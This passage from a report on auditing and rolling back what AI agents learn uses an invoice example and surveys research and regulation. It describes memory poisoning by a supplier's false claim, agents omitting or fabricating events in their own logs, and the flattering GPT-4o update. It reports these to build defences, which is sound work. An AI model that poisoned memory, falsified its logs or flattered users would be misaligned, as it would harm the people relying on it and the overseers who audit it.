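In the tests, an agent could also read another team's memory without permission if it had the memory's identifier. The service identified the agent but checked only whether it belonged to the same customer. The operator fixed this the next day, and none of 36 forbidden reads succeeded in a new test. The fault is especially relevant to audit trails because they contain many identifiers, which anyone who could see the log could have used to open the entries. Margalit and colleagues tested their own service from one customer account without comparing it with others, so an independent test would be more convincing.

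### Using the trail before an agent acts

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines the read and write logs into one graph, which the system consults before each action. The graph links each memory to its sources, its parent memories, the agent that wrote it, the agents that read it and the actions it supported. An auditor can start from an action and follow the links back to a source document.

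The system first removes memories that the agent has no permission to read. It then ranks the rest by

$$\text{score} = s \times \rho,$$

where $s$ measures how similar the memory is to the query and $\rho$ is a trust value based on the memory's ancestry. An untrusted source anywhere in the ancestry multiplies $\rho$ by 0.25, however many times agents have summarised the material since.

Missing provenance also lowers trust. By default, a memory with no recorded ancestors gets a source trust of 0.80 and a writer reliability of 0.95, so its trust $\rho$ is at most $0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.76$. High-risk actions require at least one supporting memory with a trust of 0.85 or more, so MAP-Graph will not approve such an action if none of its supporting memories has recorded ancestors.

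Wang and colleagues tested this on 2,700 invented office, software and research tasks. Some involved poisoned memories, private information or withdrawn permissions. One comparison system stored the same kinds of information with each memory but never followed the links to earlier memories.

| | Shared memory without controls | Provenance stored, links not followed | MAP-Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
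| Acceptable outcomes | 67.3% | 74.7% | 95.0% |
| Exactly the right decision | 40.9% | 46.4% | 72.7% |
| Unsafe actions, all tasks | 28.4% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Unsafe actions, poisoned tasks | 30.9% | 36.4% | 0% |

The "acceptable" figure is much higher than the one for exact decisions because it includes any cautious response to a task that the system should not have allowed. The comparison system did no better on poisoned tasks than shared memory without controls, so storing provenance helped little there until software followed the links.

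A high rate of acceptable outcomes can hide a serious fault. When Wang and colleagues removed the permission check, acceptable outcomes rose slightly, to 96.0%, but every observed attempt at an unauthorised read succeeded. A company that logged only final actions would have missed those reads. The audit trail can also be much smaller than the full graph. A compressed version cut the average number of links per task from 247 to 71, and 94.3% of outcomes were still acceptable.

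These results depend on labels that the benchmark supplied, including which sources were untrusted. The invoice company has no such label for a supplier's false claim that head office waived the form. It could mark everything from suppliers as untrusted, but MAP-Graph blocks any high-risk action that relies on an untrusted source. If the company classed payments as high-risk, the agent could never pay an invoice. The company would need to make finer distinctions, such as trusting a supplier about the amount due but not about the company's own policies.

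### When merging erases an entry's origins

MAP-Graph never merges memories, so their origins stay separate but duplicates accumulate. Jayaram and colleagues found that duplicates displace useful advice in search results, so their system combines similar lessons into guidelines. In one case it turned 290 lessons into 191 guidelines. Each guideline has a support count, the number of lessons combined into it.

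An early version of the software rebuilt the details of each merged guideline from a fixed list of fields. It silently dropped everything else, including the support count and a label that another team was using. A separate fault counted a lesson twice if the model mentioned it twice while merging. The developers now enforce a simple rule:

$$\sum_{j} \text{support}_j = \text{number of original lessons}.$$

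If the model leaves out a lesson when merging lessons into guidelines, the software carries that lesson over unchanged. Checking the total catches lost and double-counted lessons, but the total is still correct if the model merges a lesson into the wrong guideline. An auditor therefore needs a list of the original lessons as well as the count.

A guideline can have many supporting cases and still be wrong. Under one well-supported guideline, the agent had to keep fetching pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned 5 at a time, so the agent stopped after the first page. A read log can at least show when a rule influenced the decisions counted as support for it. The agent accepted all 1,800 invoices with rule 212 in view, so they aren't independent evidence for the rule.

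Sometimes nothing enters the log. In another IBM assistant, one part of the software never called the function that saves memories, so the store did not change during a 50-task evaluation, and no error appeared. Jayaram and colleagues recommend checking that the number of entries grows.

Even when the software preserves every link, the links may be incomplete. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) examined 400 memories that AI systems had written from long conversations. When the cited passages did not support a memory, a search of the earlier conversation found support in about 60% of cases, but 17% to 21% of all the memories remained unsupported. Some of these combined true facts into a claim nobody had made. For example, a user might mention moving to Boston and starting a new job, and the system might record that the user moved because of the job. An auditor who finds that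 a source doesn't support a rule should look at earlier sessions before concluding that the agent invented it.

### A retrieved rule may not be the cause

The read log shows which entries the agent received, but the agent may have ignored them. Xu, Li and Xu studied 8,000 runs of a coding agent with three memory systems. On average, 71.5% to 98.6% of the entries in a delivery were irrelevant to the task, depending on the system. Of the relevant ones, 51.3% to 79.7% went unused. The agent acted on only 0.4% to 4.1% of the entries it received.

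A language model judged whether the agent had used an entry by comparing the entry with everything else the agent could already see, then following the agent's later actions. It counted an entry as used only if there was evidence linking an action to that entry in particular. For instance, running the tests after reading "run the tests" is weak evidence, because a coding agent would normally run them anyway. For about half of the entries the agent used, the first action they influenced came at a later step than the one where the entry appeared, so an auditor needs to look beyond the agent's next action.

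The agent acted on 714 entries. The judge found that 421 helped and 16 did harm, and it could not determine the effect of 213. It assessed what happened in each run, not what would have happened without the entry. An agent that pays invoices might also use its memory more often, because a payment rule applies directly to the task.

The entries in the read log are best treated as possible causes of the decision. The company could test rule 212 by running the tap invoice again with and without it, keeping everything else the same. If the agent accepts the invoice in all ten runs with the rule and in none without it, the rule is almost certainly the cause. Several runs are necessary because the agent can give different answers even when nothing has changed. The company also needs the original model version and input to repeat the decision faithfully.

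### When the lesson is in the weights

If the company had trained its model on past decisions, there would be no rule 212 to find, but a log could still identify the model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a log with identifiers for the model, the training data and the deployment. An auditor can use it to see who approved a model for use and when.

This only narrows the search to a batch of training data. Three months of the company's decisions would cover 60,000 invoices, including the plumber's bill. To find out whether that bill mattered, the company would have to retrain the model without it and compare the results. Cursor's fastest pace is one new coding model every five hours, which could produce more than 400 versions to consider in three months.

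### Protecting the log from changes

A log is weak evidence if the people or agents it describes can edit it. One protection is an append-only log, where each new record includes a hash of the record before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, uses a chain of roughly this form:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, i,\, r_i).$$

Here $r_i$ is the content of record $i$, $h_i$ is its hash and $H$ is the hash function. If someone changes the approver of rule 212, the hash of that record no longer matches. Someone who controls the entire log could recalculate all the later hashes, so the company should regularly store a copy of the latest hash where that person can't alter it.

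Keeping an audit trail takes little time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a design that needs about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. If each of the company's 20,000 monthly invoices produced 20 events, the records would take up about 205 megabytes a month, not counting the stored text.

Writers can also sign their entries with a private key, which proves who wrote them. But as Ouyang and Hou point out, a signature doesn't show what an entry was derived from. If an agent summarises a supplier's false claim about a waiver, the summary carries the agent's own valid signature, so the parent links are still needed to trace the claim to the supplier.

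Hashes and signatures cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. Checking the hash chain of a log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for tamper-evident logs, explicitly does not aim to guarantee that the log is complete. The invoice company should therefore record requests and payments in a separate system that the agent has to go through.

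### Deleting personal data from a permanent log

A permanent log can conflict with a request to delete personal data. Suppose the agent stored the plumber's mobile number, and the plumber asks the company to delete it. Removing the whole record would break the hash chain and lose the evidence of who changed what, but leaving the record intact would keep the number in the log.

Redaction is a compromise that removes a record's content but keeps evidence of the edit. When a customer redacts a version of a Claude memory, Anthropic erases that version's text, file path, size and hash, but keeps the time of the change and the identity of whoever made it. The customer can't redact the current version of a memory still in use without first replacing that version or deleting the memory.

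The aiAuthZ design applies redaction to a hash chain. It encrypts the stored content and calculates the chain from a hash of the content, so clearing the encrypted text doesn't break the chain. The system also logs the redaction. If the deleted content was a phone number, someone could still recover it from the hash, because there are few enough phone numbers to hash them all and look for a match. Anthropic avoids this by erasing the hash as well. A system that needs to keep the hash could combine the number with a random secret before hashing, then destroy the secret along with the text.

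Redacting one record doesn't remove the number from other places it may be stored, such as the original session, memories that agents derived from the entry, and versions the company exported to keep for more than 30 days. Parent links help the company find the derived memories, but it has to track the exports itself. Storing contact details separately from rules can make this easier. A rule about emergency repairs doesn't need the plumber's number, and the company could then redact the number without losing the text that explains 1,440 bad payments.

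## Rollback and what it leaves behind

An audit trail can show a company which learned rule caused a bad payment. To undo the rule, the company can switch it off, restore an entry's earlier text, restore a snapshot of the whole memory store, or point the agent back to an earlier store or model. Methods that undo more bad learning usually discard more good learning too, and none of them recovers money the agent has already paid.

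Suppose the invoice company discovers rule 212, which accepts repair invoices without a work authorization form, after two weeks instead of three months. By then the agent has accepted 300 such invoices, 60 for real emergencies and 240 by mistake. Agents have also written three descendants of rule 212 (rules based on it or on work done under it) and six good, unrelated rules.

| Method | What it removes | Good learning it loses |
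|---|---|---|
| Switch off one rule | Rule 212 | None |
| Restore one entry's earlier text | All later edits to that entry | Any good edits among them |
| Restore a snapshot from before rule 212 | Rule 212 and its three descendants | The six unrelated rules and any sound descendant |
| Return to an earlier store or model | Everything that only the newer one contains | Every good change in the newer one |

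### Four kinds of rollback

Omran and colleagues gave every correction rule in Agent Gym an on/off flag, so someone can disable a rule without deleting its text or history. If a correction rule had caused the 300 acceptances, the company could compare the agent's original output with the corrected one to see which invoices the agent would otherwise have returned. The company can't make this comparison for a rule that an agent reads from a memory store, so it has to rely on the read log.

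Restoring an earlier version helps when an agent has spoiled an entry that used to be right. Suppose an agent adds a wrong discount to a supplier's entry, and a week later adds the supplier's correct new address. Restoring the version from before the discount would also remove the new address, so somebody should compare the versions first. Rule 212 has no earlier version, so the company can only delete it or write a better one.

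Claude's memory has no restore command, so Anthropic tells operators to fetch the version they want and write its text back, or to create the memory again if it has been deleted. The restored text becomes a new version, so the history shows both the mistake and the repair. Operators can send a hash of the text they expect to replace. If an agent has edited the memory since then, the hashes don't match and the platform rejects the write.

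Anthropic's *Memory Stores*, the reference page for managing whole stores, lists no restore command either. A company could write a program that restores each memory's last version from before 10 March, when the agent proposed rule 212, and deletes every memory created since. A store can hold 2,000 memories, and agents would have to stop writing to it while the program ran. Agent Gym makes rollback easier by saving a timestamped backup of all its rules before every change.

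A snapshot is most useful when nobody can tell which entries are bad, for example after an attacker has planted several. The older the snapshot, the more good rules are lost by restoring it. If the store gains three good rules a week, restoring the 10 March snapshot loses six after two weeks and about 36 after twelve. The company can add them back from the write log if it keeps the log outside the snapshot.

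A snapshot also contains things the company has since removed on purpose. If the company withdrew a manager's authority to approve payments on 15 March and deleted a plumber's phone number on 17 March, a snapshot from before those dates still has both. Ding and colleagues hold that an agent's authority may narrow over time but must never silently widen again, and a restore that brought back the manager's authority unnoticed would break that principle. The company should repeat its withdrawals and deletions before agents use the restored store.

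Returning to an earlier store is simplest after dreaming. Anthropic keeps the original store, so the company can attach it to new sessions if Claude's reorganised copy is faulty. Sessions already running can't switch stores, so the company has to end them. It also loses anything agents have written to the copy.

Anthropic suggests archiving or deleting the original store after moving to the copy. Archiving is permanent, and nobody can attach an archived store to a new session, so a company that follows this suggestion too soon loses its easiest way to roll back. It would do better to keep the original for a few weeks without attaching it to any session.

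### What remains after the rule is gone

Deleting rule 212 alone leaves all three descendants in use and, as Wang and colleagues point out, leaves the task records unchanged. Even restoring a full snapshot of the rules leaves 300 acceptances in the payment records, so the company has to keep those records out of future learning until someone corrects them.

When a source is deleted or changed, ordinary memory systems do little about its descendants. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing systems by deleting, correcting or making obsolete some of the sources behind agents' summaries, saved results and skills. The systems left 70% to 94% of the affected items available to the agent, depending on the system and the type of change. They weren't designed to trace descendants, so these figures show what happens if a company updates the source and does nothing else.

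However, many descendants of a wrong memory are still right, so deleting them all would be wasteful. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, simulated a supply-chain assistant that received 24 facts, six of them wrong. The assistant answered yes-or-no questions and saved its conclusions, some of which it used to reach later ones. An audit eventually corrected each wrong fact, but only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed to change.

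Leaving those bad conclusions in memory still made the assistant less accurate. On questions asked after a correction, it was right 90.7% of the time with an outdated conclusion in memory and 99.6% without it.

A descendant can survive a rollback if it has other support. Suppose a rule allows a system to trust a supplier if its past invoices were accurate or head office has vetted it, and the system believes both. If the invoices turn out to be inaccurate, the vetting is still enough to justify trusting the supplier. But if the rule requires both conditions, the trust is no longer justified once either one fails. Chae and colleagues point out that a system which keeps every descendant with at least one unaffected source will therefore keep some that it should remove.

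### A procedure for rule 212 and its descendants

Zhao and colleagues withdraw every affected item first, then build replacements, test them and return only those that pass. The same order works for the invoice company:

1. **Stop the rule.** The company switches off rule 212 in all 40 offices. The agent goes back to returning repair invoices that lack the form, including those for emergencies.
2. **Find its descendants.** The write log's parent links, and the links from later rules to the task records behind them, lead to three rules.
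3. **Quarantine them.** Agents can no longer read the three rules, but the company keeps the text. The six unrelated rules stay in use.
4. **Retest.** Someone tests each quarantined rule without rule 212, on past invoices with checked answers.
5. **Restore what holds.** Sound rules return unchanged, and repairable ones return with narrower conditions after a new approval.
6. **List the decisions to correct.** The read log supplies every invoice that the agent accepted with rule 212 or a faulty descendant in view.

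The three descendants might have different outcomes:

| Descendant | Result of the retest | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A new boiler counts as a repair and needs no form | Contradicts the written policy | Delete |
| Pay night-time call-outs at once, without waiting for the form | Right for emergencies, wrong for planned night work | Limit to emergencies, and request the form afterwards |
| Charge plumbers' invoices to the building maintenance budget | Agrees with the accounts department's list | Restore unchanged |

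This keeps seven of the nine rules added since rule 212 unchanged, and an improved version of an eighth. Restoring the snapshot would have removed all nine.

The company needs to quarantine the descendants before testing them, even though this makes some good rules unavailable for a while. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, skipping the quarantine cut repair time roughly in half, but every affected item stayed in use until the repair was finished.

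Testing also has to cover more than one kind of fault. When Zhao and colleagues checked only the format of replacements, 88.6% of the faulty ones passed, and 29.8% passed when they tested only for regressions on tasks. The invoice company can't take the right answers for these tests from its payment records, because they list the 240 mistakes as correct.

A large family of descendants may be too expensive to repair completely. Zhao and colleagues give each item $i$ a value $w_i$ and a repair cost $c_i$, and choose which to repair by solving

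$$\max_x \sum_i (w_i-\lambda c_i)x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 for an item chosen for repair and 0 otherwise. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on saving money. The system may repair an item only if it also repairs every affected item that the first one needs. It recovered 91% to 94% of the items that attempting every possible repair would have recovered, at 57% to 76% of the cost. With three descendants, the company can simply examine them all.

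Many items never returned to use. After a source was corrected, the system restored 45% of potentially repairable items on one benchmark and 33% on the other. After a deletion, it restored 22% and 5%, because many items couldn't be rebuilt without the deleted source. Chae and colleagues found that many more items survived, because the conclusions they tested often had other support. But on a public benchmark where each answer depended on a single chain of facts, they also found that nearly every descendant needed repair.

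### When the links are incomplete

The procedure can withdraw only the descendants it finds. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the provenance links at random, 17.7% of affected items stayed in use. With 5% missing, the figure was 61.8%. If each item depended on an unbroken chain of 19 links, and a share $d$ of links were missing, the expected proportion would be

$$1-(1-d)^{19},$$

which gives 17% and 62%. Long families are therefore vulnerable even to good but imperfect records. Rule 212's descendants are each one link away, so with 1% of links missing, the chance of overlooking at least one of the three is only 3%. The risk grows with every month that agents build new rules on the old ones.

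Chae and colleagues got a more encouraging result with far fewer links. They asked a language model to record only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, those links led to about half of a fact's descendants, but to at least 95% of the descendants that needed repair. The same number of randomly selected links led to only about two thirds of the descendants that needed repair.

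The two studies are compatible because the effect of a missing link depends on which link it is. A company can safely omit an entry that the agent saw but didn't need, but not the one that made it write the rule. Chae and colleagues used yes-or-no questions with exact logical rules, where the model could tell fairly easily what supported an answer. Until somebody shows that models can do this for messy business rules, the invoice company should record every entry the agent had in view and accept some unnecessary retesting.

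### Payments and other outside effects

Ding and colleagues distinguish between undoing a change in the agent's memory, undoing a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world. Few of the systems they surveyed offer any rollback, and fewer still can deal with outside effects.

The company's list starts with the 300 invoices that the agent accepted under rule 212. Someone needs 20 hours, at four minutes per invoice, to separate the 60 emergencies from the 240 mistakes. The boiler rule adds, say, five more mistakes that a search for repair invoices would miss. For most of the 245 mistakes, somebody probably ordered the work, so the sensible remedy is to ask the supplier for the missing form. The company needs a refund only if nobody ordered the work.

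A rollback can also cause new payments. Ding and colleagues describe research in which an agent, after returning to an earlier saved state, sent its requests again in slightly different words, and outside services treated them as new. If the company restores the agent's task list from 10 March along with its rules, invoices that the agent has paid since then may appear as unpaid. The agent could also reuse an approval that a manager gave for one payment only.

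To avoid paying a supplier twice after a rollback, the company should keep its record of completed payments outside anything it rolls back. The restored agent should read past results from that record instead of repeating the actions. The payment system can also refuse a second payment for the same supplier and invoice number. Ordinary code should make that check, because the restored agent has no memory of the first payment.

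### Withdrawing a model

If the lesson is in a model's weights, the company can redeploy the previous model, but it can't choose which lessons to lose. OpenAI did this with the ChatGPT update that flattered users, a new version of GPT-4o that it released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so the faulty default reached many people.

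The update combined several changes, so going back to the earlier model removed all of them, including any beneficial ones. By contrast, when an instruction to be less wordy made Claude Code worse in April 2026, Anthropic could remove just that instruction.

A company that releases updates more often can lose less by rolling one back. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch, so each one contained many changes. Cursor can release a new coding model every five hours, so going back one version loses only a few hours of learning if Cursor notices the problem in time.

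Withdrawing the model did not change the training method that had produced it. In its first statement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Training the next model the same way could have brought the flattery back, much as the invoice agent could relearn rule 212 from its own payment records. OpenAI therefore also planned to refine its training techniques and its standing instructions to the model. Neither the withdrawal nor these changes could reverse decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

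### Removing one lesson from the weights

Machine unlearning means trying to remove the influence of particular training data from a model while keeping its other abilities. The most direct method is to retrain the model without that data, which takes a lot of compute. Methods that need less compute adjust the existing weights so that the model stops producing what it learned from that data.

Zhao and colleagues compared eight methods on add-on weights for a small model that uses software tools. The table shows four of them.

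| Method | Unwanted behaviour suppressed | Other ability kept | Attempts that passed the checks | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training again without the data | 91.8% | 96.2% | 92.5% | 8.4 |
| LUNE | 86.4% | 93.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| BLUR | 88.2% | 91.9% | 82.1% | 3.7 |
| RMU | 78.9% | 91.1% | 71.6% | 1.5 |

LUNE came fairly close to matching retraining and used about an eighth of the computing time, but 15% of its attempts failed the checks. Even retraining didn't suppress everything, perhaps because the model learned some of the same behaviour from the remaining examples. These results come from one small model released in 2023, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models in current products.

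A company that stores lessons in both text and weights has to repair both. When Zhao and colleagues used LUNE to repair only the weights, 83.4% of the agent's later actions still used invalid information, because the old notes and procedures remained available. When they repaired only the stored items, no later actions used outdated entries, but the weights still held most of the unwanted behaviour. Repairing both eliminated the use of outdated entries and suppressed 86.4% of the unwanted behaviour in the weights.

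It is also hard to prove that a model has forgotten something. Ding and colleagues cite work in which rephrased questions recovered supposedly removed knowledge, and other work in which a dishonest provider could keep the data and still pass a verification test. The outcome of unlearning can also depend on the order of a model's training stages. An operator who wants unlearning to match the result of retraining needs a record of that order, which most systems don't keep.

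Unlearning in 2026 can therefore reduce a behaviour, but it is a poor substitute for keeping lessons separate from the start. If the invoice company must train a model on its decisions, it could train a separate add-on for each type of invoice and detach the one for repairs if it goes wrong. It could also leave the model unchanged and use ordinary code to return every repair invoice that lacks a form. The bad lesson would still be in the weights, but the code would stop the model from approving those payments.

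### Who may reverse a shared change

Removing a shared rule, like adding one, affects people who had no part in writing it. After two weeks, some offices may have told their suppliers not to send forms for repairs. If head office switches off rule 212 overnight, the agent will return those suppliers' invoices even though they followed the instructions they were given. Head office still has to stop the rule, but it should use the read log to find and notify the offices that used it, and let suppliers send forms late for work they have already done.

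Stopping a rule needs to be quick, but removing it permanently can wait for a proper decision. At 24 wrong acceptances per working day, a two-day search for the right manager results in 48 more. A clerk in any office should be able to pause a rule that relaxes a check, such as rule 212, because the pause only restores the earlier caution. Pausing a rule that adds a check is more dangerous. Someone planning a fraud might want to switch off a rule that holds payments to newly changed bank accounts, so pausing it should need the same approval as a new payment rule.

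Each shared rule should belong to a role, such as head of payments, whose current holder decides whether to delete the rule, restore it or narrow its scope. The person who approved a rule is not always the right one to reverse it. The clerk in office 17, for example, approved rule 212 for 39 other offices and may since have changed jobs. If a rule works in 39 offices and fails in one, narrowing its scope is usually better than deleting it.

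Software can enforce part of this. Anthropic lets a shared store be made read-only for agents, so an office's agent can't add or undo shared rules. An office could still write an exception in its own store, but its agent would then see two contradictory instructions and might follow either.

Researchers have given these questions little attention. Ding and colleagues found that work on consistent ways to undo changes deals almost entirely with single agents. They also found no benchmark for reversing a change after the authority behind it has lapsed, which is the company's situation if the clerk has left.

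### Rehearsing a rollback

Ding and colleagues found no established targets for how quickly an agent should recover or how much learning it may lose, so a company has to measure its own performance. It can do this on a copy of the memory store, with the payment system disconnected so that the exercise can't trigger payments.

Someone plants a faulty rule in the copy and lets agents work with it long enough to write descendants. A colleague who doesn't know what the rule says then receives one bad decision and must trace it, stop the rule and complete the procedure. The company records how long it took to stop the rule, how many descendants the colleague found, how many good rules became unavailable and whether the list of decisions was complete. If a faulty rule causes 24 mistakes per working day, stopping it in one hour instead of eight would prevent 21 of them.

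Finding three descendants out of three is weak evidence that the provenance links are reliable. If the exercise creates 50 descendants and the procedure finds them all, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 6% of similar ones. The exercise should include descendants several links away from the planted rule, because those are the easiest to miss.

The company should also rehearse rolling back an old fault. A version of a Claude memory from two weeks ago will still be there, but one from three months ago may be gone unless somebody exported it. Restoring the exported copy would show whether the file is complete and whether the people on duty know how to use it.

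## What laws and standards require of systems that keep learning

The invoice company has good reasons of its own to approve, record and undo what its agent learns, but few legal reasons as of December 2026. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules for systems that keep learning, but they cover only high-risk systems and don't start to apply until December 2027. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a plan for future changes to a medical device, so that its maker doesn't need separate authorisation for each one. Data protection law already covers many memory stores, but only the personal data in them.

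### When the EU rules apply

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets heavy obligations for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, such as screening job applicants, or because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an independent safety assessment under the laws in Annex I. Most obligations fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

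The high-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them:

| High-risk systems | Obligations apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

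The amendment didn't change the wording of the most relevant provisions, which cover logs, human oversight, feedback loops and planned changes. The rule on planned changes has formally applied since August 2026, but it has little effect yet because it concerns assessments against requirements that start later.

Other systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment doesn't settle whether learning counts as a change of design. A provider could argue that the ability to learn was always part of the design, so it stays the same however many rules the system learns. That argument is convincing when the system learns a supplier's new account number, but much less so when it learns a rule that removes a safety check.

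### Feedback loops and planted data

The European Commission's *Article 15* page directly addresses systems that continue to learn. Their providers must do as much as they can to prevent "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". This problem closely resembles error reproduction, in which the invoice agent's 1,800 acceptances under a faulty rule become its evidence for a new one.

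The Act lets the provider choose how to meet the obligation. Excluding records made under withdrawn rules could help, as could an approval gate or an acceptance test. The scope of "biased" is also unclear. It could mean any systematic error, or only unfair treatment of people, in which case a rule that wrongly accepts repair invoices may fall outside it. On either reading, a high-risk provider couldn't ignore the problem, because the same article requires resilience to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

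Article 15 also requires protection against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's behaviour or outputs by exploiting its weaknesses. This duty probably covers memory poisoning, such as a supplier's false note in a memory store. The article also lists data poisoning as an example, but describes it as manipulating the training data. The supplier's note isn't training data in the usual sense, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

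### Logs that may not reach back far enough

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release and follow its operation.

The Act doesn't mention memory entries, parent links or approvers. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it lists the minimum contents of the log, including the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events are relevant themselves. A system that keeps learning would almost certainly need a write log, because nobody could otherwise tell when learning had substantially modified it. The case for a read log is less explicit, but it is hard to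 monitor an agent properly without knowing which rules it had read.

Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The Act sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months would have been enough for the auditor who traced a June payment to a rule from March. But if the company deleted each record after six months, the approval of 10 March would disappear in September, and an auditor in November could not identify the clerk who gave it. A provider should therefore keep the record of a learned change for as long as the change can influence decisions, plus the time it might take to discover a mistake.

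### Overseeing outputs

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, human overseers of a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article does not require them to approve what the system learns.

An overseer could do much of what this list requires while a faulty rule stayed in use. A clerk who reverses one wrongly accepted invoice has overridden an output, but the agent will accept the next one like it. A stop button would halt the processing of all 20,000 monthly invoices without identifying the faulty rule. But overseers must also be able to address malfunctions, which gives a provider some reason to show them the learned rules and let them switch one off.

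The Act does require approval of individual results in one case. A deployer generally may not act on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act has no similar rule for learned changes.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), argues that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause that bias, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. Surveys of developers suggest that knowing about a risk doesn't ensure close review.

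### Changes planned in advance

Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which it was assessed. The definition doesn't depend on how the system stores the change, so a new sentence in a memory store could count, just as new weights could.

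According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* page describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and adds that the provider must have assessed the changes during the original assessment.

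It is unclear how precisely a provider must describe what a system will learn. "The agent will learn from corrections" covers every possible rule, including one that removes a safeguard, so it can hardly count as determining a change in advance. Providers can't list every future rule, but a workable description would probably state what kinds of rule the agent may learn, which checks no rule may alter, and how far accuracy may fall before learning stops.

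CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper from a series with support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gives examples of how uncertain the boundary of "substantial modification" is. In one, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. It then uses the system to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds analysis of video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment didn't anticipate it.

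Routine updates are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the system on the latest twelve months of applications, which could slightly change how its accuracy differs between demographic groups. The retailer might also use settings supplied by the vendor to lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. This could change who gets an interview, even though the code and training data stay the same. A learned rule can have the same effect, so editing its text isn't necessarily a minor change.

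A planned change to one system can also cause problems in unchanged systems that depend on it. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery. A second system uses that estimate when advising on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Its estimates now mean something different from those the other two systems were tested with, and the alarms may become less reliable. Each provider may have complied with the rule on modifications, but the combined system has changed. Agents that share a memory store have the same weakness if each company or team tests only its own agent.

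CERRE also points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad plan allows more learning without reassessment, so providers have an incentive to write vague plans. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, and they will need to limit how vague a plan can be.

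Providers must keep monitoring their systems after release. According to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, this monitoring is key to dealing promptly with risks from systems that continue to learn. Assessors can judge the limits on learning before release, but only monitoring can show what a system has learned within those limits.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

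The FDA has a more developed version of the same idea. A maker of medical software can ask the agency to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA first issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. The process has five steps:

1. **Describe the changes.** The maker lists specific future modifications, such as retraining the software to work with another type of scanner. It explains whether each change will happen automatically and whether every device will receive the same version.
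2. **Write the protocol.** The maker specifies the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and the way it will release updates and inform users.
3. **Assess the impact.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the protocol controls the risks, and considers the combined effect of all the changes.
4. **Get authorisation.** The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
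5. **Make the changes.** The maker follows the protocol and documents the results. A change that fits the plan and passes its tests needs no new submission. For any other change, the maker must follow the ordinary rules, which may require one.

Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist ultrasound training capture images of the heart, was an early example. The FDA authorised it in February 2020. In its 2021 action plan for medical AI software, the agency highlighted the maker's use of a predetermined change control plan for future modifications.

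The FDA approves a class of changes and the tests they must pass, and the maker then decides whether each change qualifies. At Nanonets, a person decides on each rule. Approving a class takes much less work, but it protects people only if the class has clear limits and the tests detect the faults that matter.

The invoice company could use both methods. Head office might approve a plan that lets agents learn date formats and budget codes without asking, provided that each new rule passes a test on past invoices. Any rule that relaxes a payment check, such as the one about missing forms, would still go to a reviewer. If 90 of the company's 120 daily proposals fell within the plan, reviewing the other 30 at four minutes each would take two hours, instead of eight hours for all 120.

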